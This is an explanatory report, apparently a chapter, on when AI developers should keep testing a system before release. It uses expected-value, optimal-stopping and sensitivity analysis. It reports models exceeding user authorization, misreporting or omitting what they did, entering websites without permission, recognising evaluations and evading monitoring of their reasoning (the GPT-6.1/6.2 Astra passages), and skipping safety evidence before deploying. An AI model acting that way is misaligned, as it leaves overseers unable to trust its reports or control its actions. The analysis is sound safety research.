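Different parties can pay for a test, choose it and act on the result. It is usually reasonable for the developer to pay, since it profits from the release. But whoever chooses the test should count the harm to everyone, or they will stop too soon or pick a test that is easy to pass. They should also count the expense of testing and the losses from delay, or they will ask for too much, like the regulator who isn't paying. Setting the standard before testing starts helps with both problems. Where a result would inform many developers, as in the two-developer example, shared or public funding makes more sense than asking one company to pay for all of them.

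Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. They receive an almost complete version of the report and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about release. The reviewers can criticize the company's choice of evidence but cannot order another test.

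### Do AI models look before they deploy?

AI models may increasingly make such choices when they manage software for companies. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models on a benchmark called SAFE. Each model played a professional about to deploy a system in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. It could inspect a safety report first or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Tafveez created 900 scenarios by varying the probability and severity of a problem, the penalty for inspecting and the way the evidence was presented, and ran each scenario five times.

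| Model | Inspected the report when offered one | Inspected when the possible problem was negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% |

The severity of the possible problem had the largest effect on whether the models inspected. When the problem was serious, o3 inspected 89% of the time and the others nearly always did. The number of points deducted for inspecting also mattered. In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, chosen partly because the models' choices there were easy to shift, all four always inspected when there was no deduction and inspecting carried no further duties. With a 60-point deduction, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8 and to between 18% and 33% for the rest.

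Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, which Tafveez contrasts with the models' constant talk of expected value. The contrast may be weaker than it looks. If every problem would cause a failure, inspecting gains 150 points times the probability of a problem, or 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model that maximized expected value would then change its choice only where inspection cost 30 or 60 points. If only medium and high-severity problems cause failures, its choice would change in a quarter of the scenarios with a numerical cost, so the inspection rate should rise by about 25 percentage points. This would not explain why o3 inspected slightly less at 70% than at 40%.

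Tafveez also tested for deliberate ignorance. In experiments, some people avoid learning how a selfish choice affects others, because knowing would make the choice harder to justify. The models mostly didn't behave this way. Having to fix whatever they found reduced how often they looked much less than having to pay to look did. However, o3 inspected free evidence only 40% of the time when doing so might delay or cancel the deployment.

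This is limited evidence about how companies behave. The models answered a single prompt that listed the option to inspect and what they would give up to use it, while a company has to notice that evidence is missing and decide what test would supply it. The models also had no competitors, investors or customers. Most importantly, the 150-point penalty fell on the model that made the decision. A developer who bears a tenth of the harm would face a penalty of 15 points, and SAFE did not test whether anyone still looks for evidence when the penalty is that small.

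## Step seven: decide when to stop

So far the developer in the running example has run one evaluation and then made a final decision. In practice, a developer can release the system, restrict it or run another round after each result. Suppose the developer can repeat the test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate as often as it likes. Each round takes 10 units of work and gives its result immediately. The results are independent, so a dangerous system has an 80% chance of being flagged in every round, whatever the earlier results.

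After the system passes the first round, the probability that it is dangerous is 0.9%, and releasing it has an expected loss of 9.2 units. A second round would be worth only 2.4 units, which is less than its price, so the developer should stop and release. Planning several more rounds would not help, because even a perfect test would be worth less than the price of one round.

After a flag, the probability of danger is 25%. Restricting the system then has an expected loss of 37.5 units, because three out of four flagged systems are safe. A pass in the second round would lower the probability only to 6.9%, still above the break-even point of 4.8%. The developer would restrict the system whatever the result, so the second round is worth nothing on its own.

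Two passes in a row would lower the probability that the system is dangerous to 1.6%, which is low enough for release. Safe systems would pass both rounds 81% of the time, and releasing them saves 0.75 × 0.81 × 50 = 30.4 units. Dangerous systems would pass both rounds 4% of the time, and releasing them loses 0.25 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 10 units. Running two more rounds is therefore worth 20.4 units, even though the first round alone is worth zero.

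Paying for both rounds in advance costs 20 units and leaves a gain of only 0.4. But the developer needs the third round only if the system passes the second, which has a 72.5% chance of happening. Waiting for that result before paying for the third round lowers the expected cost to 17.25 units and raises the gain to 3.1. A developer who considers only whether the next round by itself is worth its cost will restrict the system immediately and miss this gain.

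### Working backward

To avoid this mistake, the developer can start from the last round it might run and work backward. After that round, the only choices are to release or restrict, so the expected loss is easy to calculate. One round earlier, the developer compares the loss from stopping with the cost of another round plus the average loss after it, and keeps the smaller figure. Repeating this back to the first round gives the best choice after every possible series of results.

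Cheng and Huan (2025) prove a general rule for scientific experiments in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*. The rule is to stop when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. They call fixed cutoffs shortsighted because they don't account for what later experiments could add. In one of their simulated examples, a cutoff ends one series of experiments after a single measurement, even though later experiments would have gained more. The same cutoff lets another series run past its best stopping point because that series never reaches the cutoff.

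In the running example, the calculation gives these choices:

| Results so far | Probability of danger | Expected loss from stopping | Expected loss from continuing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 40 | 22.4 | test |
| Pass | 0.9% | 9.2 | 14.9 | release |
| Flag | 25% | 37.5 | 34.4 | test again |
| Flag, flag | 72.7% | 13.6 | 23.6 | restrict |
| Flag, pass | 6.9% | 46.6 | 28.4 | test again |
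| Flag, pass, pass | 1.6% | 16.2 | 16.6 | release |
| Flag, pass, flag | 37.2% | 31.4 | 32.6 | restrict |

The losses from continuing include the price of every later round. The developer never needs a fourth round, even if it can run as many as it wants.

Among 1,000 systems with a 4% probability of danger, this plan compares with a single test as follows:

| | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
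| Dangerous systems released | 8 | 9.3 |
| Safe systems restricted | 96 | 18.2 |
| Rounds run | 1,000 | 1,221 |
| Expected loss per system, including the tests | 22.8 | 22.4 |

Most of the benefit goes to safe systems that the first round flagged by mistake. The average gain is only 0.4 units because 87% of systems pass the first round and need no more testing. The option to repeat matters more when the developer is already inclined to restrict. A single test at 10 units was worth running when the probability was between 1.9% and 14.3%, but with repeats the range is about 1.7% to 33%. At 30%, where the single test in step two was worthless, testing with repeats gains about 1.2 units.

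These figures depend on getting results immediately. If each round took six weeks, only 7 of the system's 25 useful weeks would be left after the third round. Two more rounds after a flag would then be worth 5.7 units instead of 20.4, which is less than the cost of a single round.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for this kind of testing during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect munitions without using more than necessary. In his sequential probability ratio test, the tester compares how likely the results so far would be under each of two hypotheses, expressed as a ratio. The tester continues while the ratio is between two limits and accepts one of the hypotheses when the ratio crosses a limit.

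In the running example, the ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 8, and each pass divides it by 4.5. If the initial probability of danger is 4%, the developer should keep testing while the ratio is between about 0.41 and 12. If the first test is a pass, the ratio falls to 0.22 and the developer releases the system. If the first test is a flag, the ratio rises to 8 and the developer tests again. A second flag raises it to 64, and the developer restricts the system.

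Wald set the limits from the error rates the tester would tolerate. With 5% for each kind of error, his approximate formulas give limits of 1/19 and 19. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever hypothesis is true. His test is therefore an efficient way to reach chosen error rates, but the developer still has to decide which rates justify the price of testing. A developer using the 5% limits would test again after a first pass, spending 10 units on a round worth 2.4. The limits of 0.41 and 12 come from the backward calculation, which takes account of the losses, the price of a round and the initial probability of danger.

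The plan after a flag, in which one round is worth nothing and two are worth a good deal, illustrates a more general result. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly broad conditions, a very small amount of information adds almost nothing to the quality of a decision. If the price of information rises in proportion to the amount, a small enough amount is therefore never worth buying, though a larger amount may be. The exception in the running example is a developer exactly at the break-even probability, because any news at all can change the choice.

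### Repeats that share errors

The calculations above multiply the ratio for every new result, which is correct only if the rounds are independent once we know whether the system is dangerous. Repeats of an AI evaluation often aren't independent, because they use the same tasks, simulated setting and automated grader. If the grader wrongly flags a safe system's behavior in one task as sabotage, the system will probably behave the same way next week and be flagged again. Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's behavior but doesn't correct mistakes in the test's design.

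Suppose some share of flagged systems, whether dangerous or safe, would be flagged by every repeat of the test, and that repeat results for the rest are independent, as before. If that share is half, running two more rounds after a flag goes from a gain of 3.1 units to a loss of 3.4. Once the share exceeds about 24%, the extra rounds are no longer worthwhile, and the developer should restrict the flagged system straight away or look for a different test.

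Errors shared across rounds are more dangerous after passes than after failures. A developer who treats five passes as independent evidence divides the odds of danger by 4.5 five times, or by about 1,845 in total. If all five passes have the same cause, such as the model recognizing the test, the developer should divide by 4.5 only once.

Repeated testing also creates a temptation to stop at the first good result. A dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing any one round, but a 67% chance of passing at least one round out of five. A developer that retests after each flag and reports only the pass will mislead others, and will also mislead itself if it forgets the earlier flags. The plan in the table avoids this because it counts the first flag and requires two passes to outweigh it.

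A different kind of test usually makes a better second round than a repeat. AISI's pilot scheme, for example, moved from automated tests to expert work if the first tier found something worrying or surprising. The running example suggests that a pass can also be a reason to continue, if the first test was weak. Suppose the developer starts with the cheapest test from step two, which has 50% sensitivity and costs 2 units. A pass leaves the probability of danger at 2.3%, and the 10-unit test is then worth 13.2 units. A flag raises the probability to 17.2%, and the 10-unit test is then worth only 2.8 units if run once. Planning to run it twice, but stopping if the first run flags the system, would gain 8.8 units. The developer should therefore continue after either result.

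### A precise estimate or a settled decision

Many stopping rules depend on how precisely the tester has measured something. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, software that applies such a rule. Evaluators usually put every question to a model the same number of times, even after the answer has become clear (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). With optstop, they keep sampling only where the results are still uncertain.

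The software calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that has a 97% probability of containing the model's true average score, given the data and the statistical model. It stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen, such as 5 percentage points. It applies this rule to results on single questions and to larger groups of results, such as one model's results on one task. If reaching the chosen width would take impractically long, a fallback rule stops the sampling once the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

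Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because a model that succeeds at something dangerous in 1% of attempts may well fail all of the first few dozen. For estimated scores below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 percentage points requires an interval no wider than 1 point. It also makes the fallback rule five times stricter.

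Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, with 10 attempts at each. Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 attempts and recorded when optstop would have stopped, to compare the shortened run with the full one. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would have changed the score by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

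The savings are large partly because the full plan included many attempts per question. A plan with two or three would leave less to cut. The nine settings tested ordinary skills in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. Even the weakest model scored about 5%, so none of the settings triggered the extra caution applied near zero. Pilditch checked that feature separately, but the headline figures are a poor guide to how much a developer could save when looking for rare and dangerous behavior.

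A decision can be settled long before the estimate is precise, or remain unsettled afterward. Suppose a developer will restrict a system if it succeeds at a harmful task in more than 20% of attempts. If it succeeds in 30 of the first 40, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 57% to 86%. That range is wide, but all of it is above 20%, so the decision is clear. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points would take about 1,400 attempts and wouldn't change the decision. If the rate were close to 20%, though, a 5-point interval might still contain the cutoff, and stopping at that level of precision would leave the decision unsettled.

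The same difference appears in step two's example, in which a dangerous model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a safe one never does, and each attempt costs 0.1 units. The best fixed number of attempts was 59. A developer who can check each result as it comes in should stop at the first success, or after 60 failures. A dangerous model then takes 19 attempts on average. This saves only about 0.2 units over the fixed plan, because 96% of the models are safe and go through all 60 attempts.

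A precision rule can't derive the stopping point of 60 attempts because it doesn't include losses, prices or the initial probability of danger. For a single pool of attempts and a uniform prior (optstop's own priors differ), the interval becomes narrower than 5 points after about 80 straight failures and narrower than 1 point after about 415. Going from 60 attempts to 415 would cost 35.5 units, but the remaining expected loss is only 1.9 units. If a dangerous model succeeded in 1% of attempts instead of 5%, the developer should continue to about 140 attempts. The caution near zero makes sense for someone who doesn't know how rare the danger might be, but the factor of five between the two widths is a convention.

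AISI still has a good reason to measure precisely. It doesn't make the release decision, and its findings may go to a developer, ministers and other researchers, who face different losses from a wrong decision. An estimate can be useful to all of them even if each would have stopped testing at a different point. Cheng and Huan also value information for its own sake, as the amount learned minus the cost of the experiments. Under either approach, a developer with one decision to make can end up paying for information that wouldn't change that decision.

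### Testing on a schedule

Developers have often promised to test at fixed points instead. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

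Such schedules account for changes in the system, which the calculations above leave out. A pass applies only to the version the developer tested, and later training or better tools can make the system dangerous. In the running example, a single pass leaves the probability of danger at 0.9%, and another round is worth doing once it reaches about 1.7%. Suppose each month of updates gives a safe system a 0.25% chance of becoming dangerous, and the losses stay the same. The next test is due after about three months. But a system that had one flag and then two passes starts at 1.6%, so its next test is due after about a week.

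A fixed schedule treats these two systems alike, so some systems get tested too late or others too often. It also doesn't account for the stakes. Two systems trained with the same compute may have very different users and safeguards, and a new tool can add more capability in a week than minor training changes add in months.

But outsiders can easily check whether a company ran a test every three months, while they can hardly check whether it was right to think another test was worth less than 10 units. People who underestimate a danger will also underestimate the value of testing for it, and a developer who bears only part of the harm has an incentive to find that no test is needed. A sensible compromise is to use the schedule as a minimum and test sooner after a worrying result or a large change. If later versions might be dangerous, past passes are not by themselves a reason to drop a scheduled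 test.

### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied the same kind of reasoning to a much larger decision, when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the chance that the launch kills everyone against the deaths from disease and aging that continue while people wait. In the simplest version, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without the technology and 1,400 with it. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as

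(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the probability of catastrophe. This holds for any risk below about 97%.

In later versions, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Progress is very fast for the first weeks or months after the system exists, then slows down. It starts fast because researchers can finally study the system directly. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years before launch.

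The version with safety tests adds uncertainty about the system's initial risk. The decision-maker considers seven starting probabilities of catastrophe equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. The decision-maker runs a test each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by another 20%. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk of catastrophe. After each result, the decision-maker can launch or keep working, and Bostrom calculates the best policy numerically.

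Without the safety work, a pass would lower the average risk across the seven levels from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The tests are good at identifying very risky systems but poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass favors the safer one by a factor of only 1.125. It would take 20 passes in a row to favor it by 10 to 1, and by then the safety work between tests would have cut the risk by about 99% in the model anyway.

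The best policy usually delays launch by no more than a year or two, but by longer for systems that start out very risky. Testing improves the expected outcome compared with having the same uncertainty and no tests, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes to infrequent, insensitive tests and other assumptions of the model. The model leaves out the possibility that tests also help by showing researchers what to work on.

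For ordinary releases too, the decision-maker should choose a policy instead of a date. A fixed six-month pause is too long if the system keeps passing and too short if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results affect the launch.

The recommended delays are much more doubtful. The model counts only people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations will regard extinction as a far greater loss and a delay of a few years as a relatively small one, so they may want to wait much longer. Bostrom acknowledges this but leaves that perspective for later work, citing an earlier paper of his in which very long delays could be justified. The benefits are speculative too, since nobody knows whether such a system would let people live for centuries.

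The model also makes the most dangerous systems the easiest to catch, since a system with a 99% risk fails 99% of the time. A real system that had dangerous goals and was capable enough to recognize a test might pass more often than a clumsy but harmless one, in which case passes would be a poor reason to launch early. The model also treats each result as independent given the current risk, so repeated passes can't come from a flaw that all the tests share. If real passes did come from such a flaw, following the policy would mean launching too early in the cases where testing was supposed to help.

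### GPT-6.1 Astra: repair instead of another round

Bostrom distinguishes between using safety work to make a system safer and using it to find out how safe the system is. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows why this difference matters when deciding when to stop. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

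Internal tests found that OpenAI's next Astra model went beyond what users had authorized and misreported what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its actions. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model did not tell people about some things it had done or left undone. This was a step backward for OpenAI, which had described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope than the model before it.

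These results were more worrying because there was already evidence from outside the laboratory that this kind of fault could do real harm. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, as the Associated Press reported. Users already had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, so withholding the new version denied them only the improvement. The loss from an unnecessary restriction was therefore probably modest.

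Another evaluation could have measured more exactly how much worse the model was, but it was unlikely to make release the better choice. It might have been worth running if OpenAI had suspected that the two tests were wrong, for example because the grader had misread the model's reports. Nothing Jain said publicly suggests this. She described a trade-off in training between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. More testing can show where a model falls between those extremes, but developers would have to change the model to shift that balance.

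The running example gives an idea of the difference in value. After two flags, the probability of danger is 72.7%. A perfect test of the unchanged system would be worth 13.6 units, because it would allow the developer to release the 27.3% of such systems that are safe. Suppose a repair could instead lower the probability of danger to 0.9% without making the system less useful. Releasing the repaired system would be worth about 40.4 units more than restricting the original one:

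0.991 × 50 − 0.009 × 1,000 ≈ 40.4.

The developer should therefore choose the repair even if it costs up to 26.8 units more than the perfect test. In practice, the developer won't know whether the repair will work, so testing becomes valuable again as soon as the repair is finished. The earlier results describe the system before the repair, so the developer has to estimate the probability of danger again. It should also keep some tests out of the repair work. If engineers adjust the model until it passes the same two evaluations, a pass may show only that the model has learned those evaluations.

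AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Davis (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's account, wrote that the company would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and guardrails, and use the same base model for further research. The decision was therefore a lasting restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra, and the further work went into later models.

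OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes highlights from the card that describe both new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 was meant as the repaired version, the repair was incomplete, and OpenAI evidently judged what remained to be acceptable.

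That judgment was also harder to check than the one in September. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores don't prove that, but a pass from GPT-6.2 Astra is probably weaker evidence than the same pass from its predecessor. Running the same evaluations again would do little to fix this, but a test that is harder for the model to recognize could be quite valuable.

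## Step eight: check whether the answer survives doubtful numbers

Most of the figures in the running example are guesses, and many of a real developer's figures would be too. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes the figures to see whether the recommendation changes. (This is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test.) According to the glossary *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, the analyst can change one figure at a time, change several together, or give each figure a probability distribution and draw values from it at random.

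The most useful figures to report for a decision are the values at which the recommendation changes. Suppose the developer can run the usual test once, for 10 units, and gets the result immediately. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Figure | Value used | Range in which the test is worth 10 units | Below the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 4% | 1.9% to 14.3% | release | restrict |
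| Loss from releasing a dangerous system | 1,000 | 463 to 4,150 | release | restrict |
| Loss from restricting a safe system | 50 | 21 to 229 | restrict | release |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 37% or more | release | |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 46% or less | | release |
| Length of the hold | none | 12.2 weeks or less | | release |

The developer should still test if any one of the first three figures is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Errors in several figures at once could more easily change that conclusion. The test is worth 11.1 units if the probability of danger is 2%, and 15.2 units if the sensitivity is 50%, but only 5.1 units if both are true.

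The analyst also has to vary the numbers over a wide enough range. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?* reviewed drug companies' submissions to a South Korean committee and sorted the ranges tested in them by source: statistical confidence intervals, other studies, or an arbitrary 20% either way. Changing any one figure in the table by 20% would not change the recommendation to test, but that is weak reassurance if experts' estimates of the danger differ tenfold.

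A single doubtful figure can change the result. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* describes an Irish analysis of a leukemia treatment for about six children a year. The EVPI was €314,455, but it rose to €1,149,810 when the analysts changed the treatment's price. A study costing €500,000 would therefore pass the first check only at the second price.

EPA's ranking of two chemical assessments was more robust. Hagiwara reports that, for the benefit-risk regulator, the quick assessment was always better, by between $4 million and $1 trillion, although in some scenarios neither assessment was worth doing. An analyst should therefore report the robustness of the choice between tests separately from that of the decision to test at all.

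### When experts disagree

Suppose one expert puts the probability of danger at 1% and another at 10%. At 1%, the test is worth only 3.1 units, so the developer should release the system immediately. At 10%, the test is worth 20.5 units, so the developer should run the test first.

If the estimates are 2% and 14%, the experts still disagree about what to do without a test, but both think the test is worth slightly more than 10 units. Both would release the system after a pass, which lowers their estimates to 0.5% and 3.5%, and restrict it after a flag, which raises them to 14% and 57%. If everyone's estimate is between 1.9% and 14.3%, the developer can run the test without first settling how dangerous the system is.

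A manager who finds the experts' estimates of 1% and 10% equally credible should use the average probability, 5.5%. The test is then worth 31.5 units, more than at either expert's estimate, because 5.5% is close to the break-even point. Averaging the test's values at 1% and 10% would give only 11.8 units.

### Do enormous stakes always justify more testing?

Another evaluation can be worthless even when the possible disaster is very large, because a pass may be too weak as evidence to justify release (step two). If releasing a dangerous system loses 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability of danger falls to 0.5%. A system that starts at 4% is still at 0.9% after a pass, so the developer should restrict it whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.

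Higher stakes are a stronger reason to test when a system looks safer. At a 1% probability of danger, the larger loss raises the value of the test from 3.1 units to 24.6. The range of probabilities at which the test is worth at least 10 units moves from 1.9–14.3% down to 0.19–1.7%. Higher stakes therefore give developers a reason to test systems they would otherwise have released without much thought.

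For the system at 4%, a test matters only if a pass is convincing enough to allow release. With a 10% false-alarm rate, that requires very high sensitivity:

| Loss from releasing a dangerous system | Break-even probability | Sensitivity needed | Dangerous models the test must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 89% | 27 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 98.9% | about 280 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.9% | about 2,800 |

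The last column shows the number of known dangerous models the developer would need to be 95% confident of the sensitivity. Researchers might be able to build 27 varied examples, but are unlikely to build 2,800.

Tests can also be combined. At a loss of 10,000 units, two passes in a row would lower the probability of danger to 0.2%, and planning up to two rounds would gain 4.2 units after subtracting the cost of testing. As in step seven, this assumes that the rounds don't share errors.

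The developer could also test the restriction, because the example assumes that it prevents all the harm. That assumption matters more as the stakes rise. If the restriction lets through 2% of a 10,000-unit loss and the probability of danger is 4%, the expected harm is 8 units, so finding and closing the gap is worth up to that much.

### Probabilities known only as ranges

Many people doubt that anyone can honestly give a single probability of danger for a new kind of system. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision. They also think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which tests each option across many plausible futures.

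A range is often enough to apply the criterion. If the developer knows only that the probability is between 2% and 14%, the test is worth its price throughout the range. Even someone who plans for the worst case should choose the test, because the highest expected loss is 42.3 units with it, including its price, and 49 without it. If the range is 1% to 10%, the test is worth its price at some probabilities but not at others, so the developer has to narrow the range or find another reason to choose.

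Evidence can also widen a range. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation as a loss of precision that happens whatever one learns. In an example from Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The chance of black is 50% for a person who doesn't know which urn was selected. Once they know, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

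The same thing could happen with an AI system. Suppose the company used one of two data filters in training, and was equally likely to have used either. One filter is faulty and leaves 8% of systems dangerous, the other leaves none, and nobody knows which is faulty. The probability that the system is dangerous is 4% whichever filter is faulty. The training records would show which filter the company used, but reading them would widen the probability from 4% to a range of 0% to 8%, because nobody knows whether that filter is the faulty one.

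A developer who plans for the worst case would then restrict the system, because release might have an expected loss of 80 units. Judged before reading the records, at a probability of 4%, restriction is 8 units worse than release. A developer who foresaw this would accept a loss of up to 8 units to avoid reading the records, even though they are free. Good's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a single probability.

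Bradley and Steele argue that a good decision rule should never require anyone to avoid free evidence. They favor a rule that excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the range. They prove that this rule always allows people to look at free evidence, though it sometimes also allows them to refuse it. Under their rule, the developer could read the records and still release the system.

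The criterion therefore gives no answer when the flip point is inside the range, but it still works otherwise. A developer can't claim complete ignorance, though. Under the standard method of updating ranges, someone who starts by allowing every probability from 0% to 100% cannot narrow that range, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* explains, so no test could help them decide.

### Risk aversion and unwanted evidence

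Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility. Some theories of rational choice allow people to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and under these theories it can be rational to refuse free evidence. Lara Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) traces this to the risk that evidence will mislead. For example, a dangerous system might pass a test, leading the developer to release a system it would otherwise have restricted.

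*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) illustrates the problem with a lottery of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a gamble in which ticket 1 wins nothing, tickets 2 to 11 win $2,000 and the rest win $1,000. If tickets 12 to 100 instead win nothing under either option, many prefer the gamble. Someone with both preferences who learns that their ticket is between 1 and 11 faces the same choice in both cases, so the news must reverse one of the preferences. In the case where it does, they would rather not hear the news.

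In Buchak's theory, an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement weighted by *r*(*x*), where *x* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. Campbell-Moore and Salow mainly use *r*(*x*) = *x*², which gives improvements less weight.

Applying *x*² to the losses in the running example lowers the break-even probability from 4.8% to about 2.5%. At 4%, the developer would restrict the system without a test, and the test would be worth 24.9 units, slightly less than the usual 27.2. The developer would refuse a free test only if releasing a dangerous system lost between about 107 and 145 units, or between about 2,564 and 2,737. At a loss of 2,600 units, for instance, the developer would release the system after a pass, but before the test would prefer restriction to a plan that includes doing so.

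In those narrow ranges, the claim that free evidence never does harm is false for a risk-averse developer. Elsewhere in this example, risk aversion mostly changes the probability at which release becomes acceptable. Seeing the evidence cannot harm a developer who can commit in advance to restricting the system whatever the result.

If the developer is risk-averse, it also matters whether it measures a test's value by the increase in expected utility or by the most it would pay for the test. Only the second can be compared directly with the test's cost. USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026) reports that Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen think many organizations have wrongly relied on the first for decades.

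### Hazards nobody has listed

An evaluation tests for dangers that someone has already thought of. Engineers have ways to find others, such as working backward from an imagined accident or asking, for each part of a design, what would happen if there were more or less of something. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these methods were developed for systems with clearer boundaries and more predictable behavior than advanced AI. They also cite a warning that long lists of known risks can look more complete than they are.

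The developer can include a separate probability for unlisted dangers. Suppose this probability is 1%, in addition to the 4% for listed dangers, and the test flags systems with unlisted dangers no more often than safe ones. The test is still worth 25.8 units. But if the probability of unlisted dangers is above about 3.7%, a pass no longer justifies release. Above about 4.6%, even passing a perfect test for the listed dangers could not justify release.

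This objection limits the criterion, because the developer can't use the calculation to decide what to look for. The calculation does show when more testing for familiar dangers has become pointless and the time would be better spent on open-ended exploration or a limited, reversible release. The extra probability is hard to estimate, but a developer could check how often earlier systems passed every test and then showed a serious fault that nobody had looked for. Public incident databases are less helpful because many, according to Ziosi and colleagues, depend on voluntary reports and may favor events that attract attention.

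### Findings that are dangerous to produce

Some evaluations can create the danger they are meant to detect. A biological test might produce a usable weapon design, and a cyber test might produce working attacks. Ziosi and colleagues note that assessments can pose security risks, particularly in fields related to national security.

Suppose that each time the test correctly flags a dangerous system, it leaves behind a written method that would cause 5,000 units of harm if stolen, and that the chance of theft is 5%. The test does this for 3.2% of systems, so the expected harm is

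0.032 × 0.05 × 5,000 = 8 units.

The test's value falls from 27.2 units to 19.2, but the test is still worth running. That would change if the chance of theft were above about 11%.

Dangerous findings therefore change an input, sometimes enough to rule out a test. The release decision depends only on whether the system is flagged, so testers can often reduce the harm by recording the flag without keeping the method, or by stopping before the last step. But engineers may need the details for a repair, and an outside reviewer may need them to check the flag. The developer then has to weigh those uses against the danger of keeping the details.

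### Figures chosen to fit the answer

A developer who wants to release quickly can justify skipping the 10-unit test by adjusting several figures slightly. Lowering the probability of danger, the harm and the sensitivity by a quarter each, and raising the loss from restricting a safe system by a quarter, reduces the test's value from 27.2 units to 7.4. None of these changes alone would bring the value below 19.

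There is evidence from medicine that sponsors affect such calculations. Among 5,877 cost-effectiveness analyses in which a treatment improved health at extra cost, Xie and Zhou (2022) found that the estimated cost per unit of health gained was 33% lower when industry had paid for the study. They found this bias across a range of diseases and study designs.

Leaving out a figure can have an even larger effect. Resources for the Future, an economics research organization, criticized EPA's 2026 analysis of standards for new combustion turbines because it proposed to count industry's costs but not to put a value on the health benefits. Leaving out the value of the benefits favors weaker rules. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a similar omission in EPA's decision to adopt weaker limits for municipal waste combustors than it had proposed.

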